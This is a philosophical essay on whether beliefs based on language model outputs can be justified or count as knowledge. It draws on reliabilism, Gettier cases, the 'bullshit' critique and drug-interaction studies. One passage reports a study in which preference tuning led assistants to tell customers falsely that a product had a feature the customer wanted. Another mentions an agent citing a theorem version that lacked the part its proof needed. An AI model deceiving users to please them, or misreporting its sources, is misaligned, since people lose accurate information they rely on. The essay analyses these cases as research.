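# Can the output of a language model give us knowledge or justified belief?

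## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and people form beliefs about medicine, law and history from its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether those beliefs can be reasonable. Some hold that a machine for predicting text gives its users no reason to believe anything, however often its output is true. Others hold that any source can support reasonable belief if it is right often enough. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief.

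Suppose a woman takes one medicine every day and her doctor prescribes another. She asks a model whether the two interact, and it outputs that they do. The answer is correct, and she believes it.

Her case raises three questions. Does the model know that the medicines interact? Has it told her so, as a pharmacist would, or has she only read words that a machine produced? And is her own belief justified, or even knowledge? Answering one of these questions need not settle the others. A thermometer knows nothing and tells nobody anything, yet someone who reads it can know that the room is cold. A pharmacist may know about the interaction and tell her, yet she may lack justification for believing it if she has good reason to think the pharmacist is joking. So a proof that models know nothing would not by itself show that users learn nothing from them. That conclusion needs a further premise,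 such as the transmission view, on which a hearer can learn something by being told only if the speaker knows it.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

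Suppose the model responds to the woman's question by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1. About nine runs in ten will then begin with "Yes". In the others the program draws "No", and because every later token depends on that "No", it may well go on to explain fluently why the combination is harmless. The woman sees only one run. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which makes the answer more consistent but doesn't ensure that it is true.

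The probabilities come first from pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that pretraining maximises:

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is a token in the training text, the tokens after the bar are the ones just before uᵢ, and Θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Nothing in the sum refers to truth, so predicting a false sentence in the training text counts as much as predicting a true one. Truth still affects training indirectly, because people wrote the text, and many of those who wrote about drug interactions were reporting what doctors had observed. If an interaction is real and well known, more sentences will affirm it than deny it. Developers strengthen this effect when they favour books and reference works over raw web pages.

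Post-training then changes the probabilities, and it can favour true answers in two ways. In preference tuning, people compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and its scores serve as rewards. This favours a true answer only as far as the raters recognise it as true and prefer it for that reason. For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward correctness directly, using a program that checks the answer and returns +1 or −1. No such program can work out from first principles whether two medicines interact, though a developer could score answers against a database.

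*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified form of post-training in which the model is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from its pretrained probabilities. The new probability of each token is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with the estimated reward, and this calculation does not depend on which answer is true. If pretraining gave "Yes" 0.75 and "No" 0.25, and the reward triples the weight of "Yes", the new odds are 2.25 to 0.25, which yields the 0.9 and 0.1 above. If raters like reassurance and the reward triples the weight of "No" instead, the two answers become equally likely.

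Many systems can also search. The model outputs a structured request, and the software around it (Liu and others call this the harness) runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model continues. A current drug reference can then alter the answer directly, a much shorter path from the facts to the output than through pretraining, but search can still introduce errors. Liu describes a mathematical agent that needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. The system required it to quote every outside result in full, so it instead cited a real, freely available survey, whose version of the theorem lacked the part that the proof needed.

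### Belief, justification, knowledge and testimony

Belief here means outright belief. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as something close to a commitment or being sure, which is more than thinking something probable. To know a fact, one must believe it and it must be true, but these conditions are not enough. In the entry's example, William tosses a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. When it does, his belief turns out to be true, but he didn't know it would land tails because he was only guessing.

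William lacked justification, the property that makes a belief reasonable or well founded. Philosophers disagree about whether justification depends only on what is available to the believer's own mind or also on outside facts, such as how reliable the believer's methods are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a reliable process as one that produces mostly true beliefs. According to process reliabilism, a belief's justification depends entirely on whether a reliable process produced it.

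Having good reasons for a belief also differs from holding the belief because of them. Ingrid, another character in the Stanford entry, has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but ignores it and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Similarly, the woman with the two medicines may have a leaflet that lists the interaction, but if she has never read it and relies on the model's output, the leaflet does not help justify her belief. The question here is whether a belief based on the model's output is justified or counts as knowledge.

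A defeater is information that takes away justification one would otherwise have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a patient whose eye doctor warns that eye drops will make her sight unreliable for some hours. Walking home, she seems to see a puppy in a field. The drops have worn off and her eyes work perfectly, but given the warning, she ought not to believe what she sees. A user who gets a "Yes" from a model has the same sort of defeater if the model answered "No" to the same question ten minutes earlier.

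Testimony, roughly, is telling someone something, in speech or writing, as a source of belief. On the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's account, a speaker testifies only if they have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes giving testimony from receiving it. A speaker gives testimony by intending to convey information through an act of communication. A hearer receives it by reasonably taking such an act to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. On Lackey's account, the woman might therefore receive testimony from a model that intends nothing, provided that producing text for a user counts as an act of communication.

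Until 1963, philosophers commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, refuted this definition with counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge because it is true only by luck.

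The same problem can arise in the medicine case. Suppose the woman has every reason to trust the model, but this time its output depends on text about a different drug with a similar name, which also happens to interact with her daily medicine. The answer "yes" is correct, but she is right by accident. Sanford Goldberg gives a similar example with a human source. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and she believes what he tells her about where Barney has been all day. In one version, Fred knows where Barney has been. In the other, Fred has for once made the story up, and it happens to be true. Wilma hears the same thing and has the same reasons to believe it in both versions, yet it seems that she knows only in the version where Fred does. Users of a model are in Wilma's position, since the text on the screen can look the same whether or not the process that produced it tracked the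 facts.

### The ungroundedness thesis

The ungroundedness thesis is the view that all outputs of language models lack justification because of how models produce them, whether or not the outputs are true. Since outputs are text rather than beliefs, the thesis applied to users is that if someone believes a statement only because a model output it, the belief is not justified. On this view, the woman's correct belief about her medicines is no more justified than William's belief about the coin.

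The word "only" limits the thesis. If she calls a pharmacist who confirms the answer, even a defender of the thesis will say that her belief is justified, because of what the pharmacist said. A harder case is a user who has checked two hundred of a model's answers against a drug reference and found nearly all of them right. A defender can say that this user is justified by the record and not by the output. The thesis is then quite mild, because it allows anyone with a good record to point to to rely on a model. Or the defender can say that no record helps, because a system of this kind gives no support to any particular answer. Only this stronger version implies that users should stop believing what they read, and it is much harder to establish.

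Both versions of the thesis differ from the claim that models are often wrong. If a model answers 999 of 1,000 questions correctly, the thesis still implies that no belief based on its answers is justified, including beliefs based on the 999 correct ones. Another model might be wrong half the time, but make all its errors about rare drugs and flag them as uncertain. A user who believes only its unflagged answers may still be justified, and if so, the thesis is false. A single justified belief based on an output would refute the thesis, but a single correct answer would not refute a claim about how often models err.

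Recent writers do not always discuss the same claim. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that generative systems lack "internal machinery for reference, verification, or belief maintenance", an objection to their architecture that applies to every output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) objects more selectively. It holds that a model without access to tracking data makes an unjustified assertion when it outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday", because it lacks the evidence. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) denies both that an output expresses anything the system believes and that outputs are simply false. This position answers the question about the model's own knowledge but leaves open whether a user's belief based on the output can be justified or amount to knowledge.

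### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can show what a theory implies. If justification requires the speaker to vouch for a statement, and models cannot vouch, then no user gets that kind of justification from a model. But argument cannot make anyone accept the theory, and whether a model has some capacity is often an empirical question that we cannot settle by reflection. It is easier to argue from a case than to establish a theory. Because the ungroundedness thesis covers all outputs, a single convincing counterexample would refute it, as Gettier's refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, so long as people agree about what the example shows.

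Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none, but only for models that meet stated conditions. They also point out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so the proof does not show that every possible model errs. It also does not give the error rate of a particular finished product on a particular topic. Even a proof that some errors must occur would not establish the ungroundedness thesis, since people learn from pharmacists, who also make errors.

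Studies can measure how often a model is right, but a figure reported as accuracy may measure something else. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients to ChatGPT-5 and to the interaction checker of UpToDate, a clinical reference service. They report an accuracy of 65.5%. This is the share of patients, 55 of 84, for whom both tools chose the same one of two severity classes, "consider changing the therapy" or "avoid the combination", not the share of interactions that the model got right. Given how often each tool used each class, the two would have agreed by chance for about 57% of patients.

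UpToDate listed no interaction at all for 349 of the model's 726 alerts, and this result is more relevant to the woman's question. It still isn't a count of errors, because a rule-based checker can miss interactions, and Ceylan and colleagues treat UpToDate as a comparator, not the final truth. The weak point of this study is its reference standard, which *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) says to check in any such study, along with its question and whether its sample is large enough.

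The same system can also score very differently on the same patients, depending on what is measured. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a clinician grade a model's reviews of 277 patients. The system flagged every patient who had a problem, but it got all the problems and remedies right in only 46.9% of patients. Whether it counts as reliable therefore depends on whether the user believes only that there is a problem, or also what the problem is and what to do about it. Results also vary with the setting, the class of drug and the complexity of the case, as *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* notes. They become outdated as new models appear. Ceylan and colleagues used the ChatGPT-5 of September 2025, and by November 2026 Liu was writing about GPT-6 Astra. Measurement can show that a process is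 reliable, but we need a theory of justification to decide whether reliability is enough.

Some studies examine a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes an answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that these activations help predict whether an answer is accurate. Such studies can show whether an output depended on something that varies with the truth, which an error rate alone can't show. They can't settle by themselves whether that something counts as belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which examines whether models meet the truth, belief and justification conditions for knowledge, first has to define belief. It treats belief as a degree of confidence measurable as a probability. Someone who thinks belief requires more than this could accept every measurement and still deny that the model believes anything.

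Studies of users record whether people believe a model's answers, check them, or trust wrong answers as readily as right ones. On some theories this bears directly on justification, because the reliable process has to include the hearer's ability to notice when something is wrong. If the woman would have believed "No" just as easily, that counts against her belief on those theories, even though "Yes" was correct. Such studies cannot establish when trust is justified, because most people may trust a model and be wrong to do so.

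## The argument that no model output is grounded

Defenders of the view that no model output is grounded need a reason that applies to every output, and they look for it in how models produce text. Some argue that models are indifferent to truth. Others compare text generation with human judgment and conclude that models skip every step that makes a judgment worth trusting.

### Indifference to truth

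The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1986 essay that bullshit is different from lying. A liar has a view about what is true and tries to lead the hearer away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether the statement is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit deceives people about what the speaker is doing, and need not deceive them about the facts. For example, a student who bluffs through a seminar may say many true things, but is only pretending to report them.

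In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, they count an utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and they distinguish two kinds. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as when the student pretends to have done the reading. Soft bullshit lacks that intention, as when someone talks only to fill a silence. On their view, models produce at least soft bullshit, and also hard bullshit if we can ascribe to them an intention to pass for someone trying to inform us.

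To reach the ungroundedness thesis from here takes four premises:

1. Training aims at text that reads like human writing, and nothing in the process checks whether an answer is true.
2. Anything that produces statements in this way is indifferent to their truth.
3. A statement produced with indifference to truth is bullshit, even if it is true.
4. If someone believes a statement only because a source of bullshit produced it, the belief is not justified.

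Hicks and colleagues defend the first three premises. They write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that a chatbot is bullshitting "even when it says true things", so their charge covers correct answers too. But the article is mainly about what to call a model's errors. "Hallucination" suggests that a sense that usually works has misfired, and they worry that the word shifts blame from programmers and users to the program. Their argument doesn't include the fourth premise, which the ungroundedness thesis also needs.

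Their case for the second premise is that either a model has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey truths, or its intentions are to produce convincing text. The first possibility is a problem because "indifferent" then means only that the model lacks an attitude, which is also true of a rock. Hicks and colleagues reply that a model, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech. The philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan, whose objections Wyatt reports, answer that a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, whereas it is highly contentious whether a model could.

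The argument works only if "indifferent" keeps one meaning throughout, and neither of two possible meanings secures both the second and fourth premises. If it means "without an attitude to truth", the second premise may be true, but a thermometer is a counterexample to the reasoning behind the fourth, because it also has no attitude to truth and people learn the temperature from it. If "indifferent" means that the output would be the same whether or not it was true, the fourth premise is plausible, but the second no longer follows from a lack of attitudes and needs evidence about how outputs vary with the facts.

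*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, points out that Frankfurt's project was also a moral one. A speaker can deserve moral criticism and still be a good source. For example, a shop assistant might not care whether customers learn anything true, but answer their questions by reading an accurate label aloud because that is the quickest way to get rid of them. The customers still learn what is in the product.

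Other philosophers start from stronger claims. Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate in the way factual discourse requires. Whether he is right depends partly on what researchers find inside models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that outputs have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. Even if they are right, the ungroundedness thesis does not follow. Smoke has no literal meaning, yet it is a reason to believe there is a fire. Similarly, if the words "Yes, they interact" appear on the screen mostly when two medicines do interact, then their appearance is evidence of an interaction, even if the words have no literal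 meaning.

### Seven differences and "epistemia"

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that a language model does something different at each.

| Difference | Human judgment | Model output, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social experience | Starts from text |
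| Parsing | Recognises objects, people and situations | Cuts text into tokens |
| Experience | Uses memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Uses statistical associations |
| Motivation | Follows emotions, goals and values | Has no aims of its own |
| Causality | Uses causal models and asks what would have happened otherwise | Relies on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notices uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Has no such monitoring and must always produce something |
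| Value | Reflects a person's identity and morals, with real stakes | Predicts, with nothing at stake |

Proponents of this argument describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which true and false continuations come from the same probability distribution and nothing inside the process separates them. But we could describe a pharmacist's speech in the same way, since each of her next words also has some probability given what she has heard and learned. The description doesn't explain why the probabilities are what they are, and in the pharmacist's case part of the explanation is what the medicines do.

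"Epistemia" is their name for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. They say it does not depend on error rates and persists even when a system is accurate. They also call it a feature of the architecture, not a psychological quirk. Yet Quattrociocchi, in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. If epistemia is a flaw in interpretation, a user can avoid it by checking an answer against a leaflet, and it is no objection to the answer. If it belongs to the architecture, it affects every output, but this doesn't explain why a lack of evaluation inside the source would leave the user without justification.

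A printed drug reference is a problem for this argument. It perceives nothing, has no goals, cannot notice its own mistakes and contains only text, yet people form justified beliefs by reading it. A defender can fairly reply that pharmacologists evaluated its contents before it was printed. But the defender then concedes that the evaluation can happen outside the text, as long as it shapes what the text contains. People also evaluated much of what is in a model's training text, so whether the model's output is grounded depends on how much that evaluation shapes it.

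Quattrociocchi also reports an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar ratings to people, but the reasons they gave reflected patterns in language, whereas people referred to outside facts and past events. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* claims that a model can defend a judgment only by generating more plausible text. If so, the reasons the models gave are weak evidence of how they arrived at their ratings.

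Of the seven differences, metacognition affects users most directly, because they need to know when an answer is a guess. But whether models have any internal signal of their own uncertainty is an empirical question, and the earlier finding that a model's activations help predict its accuracy is some evidence that they do.

### Does predicting text reward tracking the world?

Both arguments assume that training a system to predict text does not push it towards getting the world right. Addition is a simple test of this assumption. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. Suppose a tenth of these sums appear in the training text, so that memorising them would leave the rest unsolved. A model that had learned only what sums look like might spread its probability evenly over the 1,799 possible totals, giving the correct one a log probability of about −7.5. A model whose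 parameters carry out addition could give the correct total a probability of 0.99, or a log probability of about −0.01. Pretraining maximises the sum of these log probabilities, so it favours parameters that add correctly, because the people who write out sums mostly get them right.

Medicine is similar, though messier. Many drug interactions occur because one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the other. A model that has picked up this pattern can better predict a sentence about two drugs that it has never seen mentioned together.

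Training a model to predict text can also reward falsehood, for instance when most writers repeat the same myth. Sometimes nothing in the training text settles the answer. Wyatt imagines a model trained only on medical articles published between 2000 and 2025 and asked when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. If its developers have trained it always to answer, it will output some plausible year. Even if the year is correct, believing it puts a user in the same position as William, who guessed how a coin would land. "Indifferent to truth" fairly describes this answer but not the sums. Since the same training objective could produce both, we cannot infer indifference from the objective alone.

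Post-training can weaken the link between the facts a model is given and what it says. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models acting as assistants in a simulated shop, before and after preference tuning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant's instructions said that the cheapest item had the feature a customer wanted, said that it lacked the feature, or left this open. When the instructions left it open, Llama-3-8b told the customer that the item had the feature in 20.9% of cases before tuning and 84.5% after. When the item lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The association between the facts given and the statements made, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

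Liang and colleagues also turned Frankfurt's idea into a number, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

p is the probability the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, which they treat as its belief. y is 1 if the model affirms the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it, and r is the correlation between p and y. A system that always affirmed what it gave a low probability would score near 0, because its lies would depend on what it took to be true. The index is near 1 only if p and y are nearly uncorrelated. Tuning raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the tuned model had stopped reporting the facts more than it had lost track of them.

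This is good evidence that one kind of training can produce something like indifference, but poor evidence that all outputs are ungrounded. Suppose a customer thinks the item is as likely as not to have the feature. Excluding cases where the assistant had no information, the same figures imply that a "yes" should raise the customer's confidence from 50% to 88% before tuning, but only to 59% after. A "no" should make the customer about 94% confident that the feature is missing before tuning, and about 96% confident after. The tuned model rarely answers "no", but customers have good reason to believe it when it does. However, the assistant had the relevant fact in its instructions, so the experiment tests whether it passes on information, not whether it has accurate information about the world.

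Training on checked answers counts against the claim that models are indifferent to truth. Defenders of the indifference argument can reply that the model still only draws tokens according to probabilities. But if that settles the matter, training objectives are no evidence of what a model is indifferent to, and the argument's first premise loses its force. If objectives do matter, later ones count as well as the first. The case for hard bullshit depends on this, because it assumes that passing as a human speaker became models' function when developers selected them for it. By the same reasoning, selecting models for correct answers would make correctness part of their function.

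Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also uses theories of function to answer Hicks and colleagues, and argues that earlier critics answered their argument only in part or not on its own terms. One of these theories, by the philosopher Larry Wright, holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On that theory, a model can have more than one function, and giving correct answers may be one of them in arithmetic but not in subjects where no program checks the answers.

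### When the origin of an answer matters

Critics can object that the argument that no model output is grounded commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was neither evidence for the structure nor against it, and chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results. Similarly, the fact that a text predictor produced a statement does not show that the statement is false or that nobody has good reason to believe it.

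The charge is fair against anyone who dismisses a model's proof without reading it, but much less fair against the thesis as it applies to users. People who believe something only because a model output it have nothing like the chemists' results to support it, and can judge it only by its source. They therefore ought to ask how the model works, just as someone with an anonymous letter ought to ask who wrote it.

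The origin of an output also matters because it explains how errors arise. A person who invents a reference may reveal this by hesitating or being vague. A model produces invented and real references by the same process, and both can include a plausible author, year and journal. Anyone who understands this has a defeater for beliefs based on how fluent or detailed an answer is.

That defeater undermines only trust based on fluency, so it does not affect someone who trusts a model's sums because they have checked hundreds of them. The same explanation also suggests that errors will cluster where the training text is thin or the reward favoured pleasing answers. Knowing how outputs are produced therefore supports distrust of particular kinds of answer. It would support distrust of all answers only if it showed that the process makes every true output a matter of luck, and the example of addition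 suggests that it does not.

### Moving the charge to the system or the output

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts much of the indifference argument but holds that whether it applies to a model depends on how developers have built the model. Since a mindless machine may not be a speaker at all, Fisher defines bullshit by what the model does rather than by its attitude to truth. A model bullshits if it responds to a request for facts with a statement that it has not assessed for truth or falsity. Ordinary next-token generation meets this definition, but a system that checks a draft against outside sources, retrieves a statement from a document or passes a calculation to other software does not.

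In Fisher's example, ChatGPT was asked in October 2023 about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992 that included photographers at the scene. Asked the same question a month later, it answered that there was no widely known or documented incident of this kind. Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had begun to check its outputs. But further training could have had the same effect without any checking, so the example shows that a system's behaviour can change with its make-up, but not what changed in this case.

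Fisher's definition also means that whether a system is bullshitting doesn't settle whether we should believe its answers. The definition doesn't require a system's sources to be good, so a system that checks every answer against an unreliable website isn't bullshitting, though its users may have no justification for believing it. A model that does sums correctly without checking them is bullshitting, yet its users may have good reason to rely on it.

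On Wyatt's account, Gunkel and Coghlan judge the output itself by looking for flaws such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic and pseudo-profundity. They point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, and that judging outputs avoids treating models as people. Judging outputs also lets us say that some are bullshit and others aren't. Wyatt contrasts ChatGPT's list of five philosophy articles, none of which exist, with Claude's comments on a draft paper, which identify real flaws. Hicks and colleagues would have to call both bullshit. Wyatt proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

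This fits how people ordinarily use the word, but it is too generous as a test of justification. A lucky guess at Sally Hemings's year of birth would further the inquiry, but it would not be justified. Wyatt's account is more useful here because it concerns a model's disposition to produce bullshit in a particular context, such as when it must answer questions on which it has no information. On this account, the fault lies in the relation between a model and a topic, so the same model can be a good source on one subject and a bad one on another.

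### Computer-checked proofs

In 2026 models produced proofs of long-open mathematical problems in a form that a computer can check. To produce such a proof, a person or model writes the theorem and every step in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Acceptance does not depend on how probable the text was or who wrote it. Liu's agent cited a version of a theorem that lacked the part it needed. If the agent had been writing in Lean, the checker would have rejected that step.

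A checked proof is very different from a lucky guess, but the same model may also invent a reference, so it is hard to maintain that all outputs are equally ungrounded. Defenders of the thesis can answer that the grounding comes from the checker, since we would have just as much reason to believe the theorem if a program typing random symbols had happened to produce a proof that the checker accepted. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* is compatible with this answer, since it allows that outputs can be grounded when "external mechanisms" add constraints. Some of the grounding also comes from a human reader, because the checker cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses the problem that mathematicians had in mind.

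This answer is right about someone who believes the theorem because the checker accepted it. But the reasons for the theorem are in the proof, which the model wrote, and the checker only confirms that they are good. If the proof is short enough, a mathematician can follow it without a checker and come to know the theorem from the proof. So the claim that outputs themselves never contain adequate grounds is false. This does not refute the claim about users who believe a theorem merely because a model stated it.

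It is also unclear what counts as outside the model. Some systems run a checker on each draft and show the user only what passes. The checker is outside the network but part of the product people use, so the product verifies its output even though the network alone does not. Developers train other models with rewards from a checker, but the models then answer users without it. No one checks those answers, but the earlier checking has made them more likely to be correct. In this case the grounding, if there is any, is in the model.

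### Which claims survive

The arguments may well be right that a model, as a speaker, cares about nothing and that no one vouches for its statements as a pharmacist vouches for hers. This would matter a great deal if a hearer's justification had to come from the speaker's concern or assurance, but it does not show that the model's statements are worthless as evidence.

They are also right about some outputs. If neither training, search nor a checker has made an answer depend on the facts, a user who believes it is relying on luck, even if it is true. The model's "yes" to the woman probably depends on what doctors observed if the interaction between her two medicines appears in every textbook. But if one of the medicines is so rare that the training text hardly mentions it, the same "yes" may be little more than a plausible continuation. Both answers can look the same to her, so even if hers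 is well grounded, there is still the question of whether she must be able to tell the difference for her belief to be justified.

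## What follows if reliability is what justifies belief

According to process reliabilism, the woman's belief is justified as long as a reliable process produced it, even if she knows nothing about that process and cannot tell a well-grounded "yes" from a lucky one. This makes reliabilism one of the theories most favourable to people who rely on models. But even under reliabilism, a model's overall accuracy is not enough to show that their beliefs are justified.

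### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, set out to explain justification without using terms that already imply it, such as "good grounds". In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Mathematical truths hold necessarily, so his belief could not have been false, but it isn't justified because of the way it was caused. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Goldman therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it.

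Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because people make fewer mistakes about what they see up close. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a way of forming beliefs must be, but he doesn't require it to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

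Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even good reasoning tends to produce false conclusions from false premises. Goldman calls a process belief-dependent if some of its inputs are beliefs, and belief-independent if none are. A belief-dependent process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief is justified only if it satisfies one of two rules:

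1. A reliable belief-independent process produced it.
2. A conditionally reliable belief-dependent process produced it from beliefs that were themselves justified.

Goldman then adds a condition to deal with defeaters. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that time are false. The story is a lie and his memories are genuine, but he isn't justified in continuing to trust those memories. According to Goldman, this is because Jones could have used another reliable process, thinking through what his parents told him, and doing so would have made him give up the beliefs. Such processes include recalling and assessing evidence one already has, but not always gathering more. This explains why an earlier "No" from the model would take away the woman's justification, while failing to look for a leaflet would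 not necessarily do so. A notice that the model can make mistakes is also a much weaker reason for doubt than what Jones heard, since reliable sources make mistakes too.

### From the question to the user's belief

The woman reads the screen and comes to believe that the model's answer is "yes". From this she concludes that the medicines interact. The second step is belief-dependent, and its conditional reliability is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. The model's accuracy therefore matters even if, as Goldman held with some hesitation, only events inside the believer's nervous system belong to the process.

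But that view can be too generous. Suppose the woman has a habit of believing calm, detailed answers from any source, and most of her sources are good. The habit is reliable overall, so it would justify even the beliefs she gets from a bad model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Sanford Goldberg holds that whether a belief based on testimony is justified depends partly on how reliable the testifier's own thinking is. On his view, if an informant's belief falls just short of being justified, so does the hearer's, however well the hearer's mind works.

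Goldberg has human testifiers in mind, but we can extend the idea to models, so that the process runs from the question, through the model and any tools it uses, to the user's acceptance of the answer. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) draws a similar boundary for a different purpose. Reynolds assesses an "arrangement", made up of a model and the prompts, records, tools and reviewers that are active in a particular task. A drug database belongs to the arrangement only if the system consults it, because otherwise it cannot correct the output.

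The user's acceptance is part of the process because people do not believe everything they read. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 920 right. A user who accepts every answer ends up with beliefs that are 92% true. A knowledgeable user might accept 95% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones, forming 906 beliefs, of which 874 (about 96%) are true. A third user, who prefers reassuring answers, might accept 60% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so that only about 88% of the resulting beliefs are true. The three processes differ in reliability even though the model is the same.

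In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that filtering chatbots' answers presents a new challenge. For instance, judging an answer by its fluency does not help users decide whether to believe it.

Long chains of steps raise a further problem, which Goldman acknowledges in a note. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. Yet the rules would still count the final belief as justified, because each step may be reliable enough on its own. Goldman replies that the theory describes our ordinary concept of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that the rules could be strengthened. For a system that searches, extracts a figure, converts it and calculates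 with it, the obvious way to strengthen them is to require the whole chain to be reliable.

### The generality problem

The process that causes a particular belief happens only once, so it has no rate of success. Only a type of process, which can happen many times, has one, and every particular process belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. She has used vision, which is fairly reliable. She has also relied on the shape of a leaf, and she has identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), which people are generally bad at. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type counts, reliabilism has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified.

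The same problem arises for models. Imagine a model that is right 99% of the time about capital cities, 60% of the time about the lives of obscure people, and 92% of the time overall. A user asks where a little-known Victorian botanist was born. The model correctly answers "Leeds", and the user believes it. Suppose also that a process must be right at least 90% of the time to justify a belief.

| Description of the process | Share of beliefs that are true | Is the belief about Leeds justified? |
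|---|---|---|
| Believing what this model answers | 92% | Yes |
| Believing what it answers about obscure people | 60% | No |
| Believing its answer to this exact question, if the answer never varies | 100% | Yes |

Even the 92% figure depends on what people ask. If they ask only about capitals and obscure people, about 82% of their questions must be about capitals. If they asked about each equally often, the overall figure would fall to 79.5%, and the first description would no longer justify the belief, even though the model and its answer about the botanist would be the same.

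Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general principle rather than choosing a type of process case by case, give plausible verdicts, and not bring in another theory of justification. They compare a reliabilist who appeals to "the relevant type" with someone who explains that the winner of a horse race was "the suitable type" of horse. That explains nothing without a rule for identifying the suitable type in advance.

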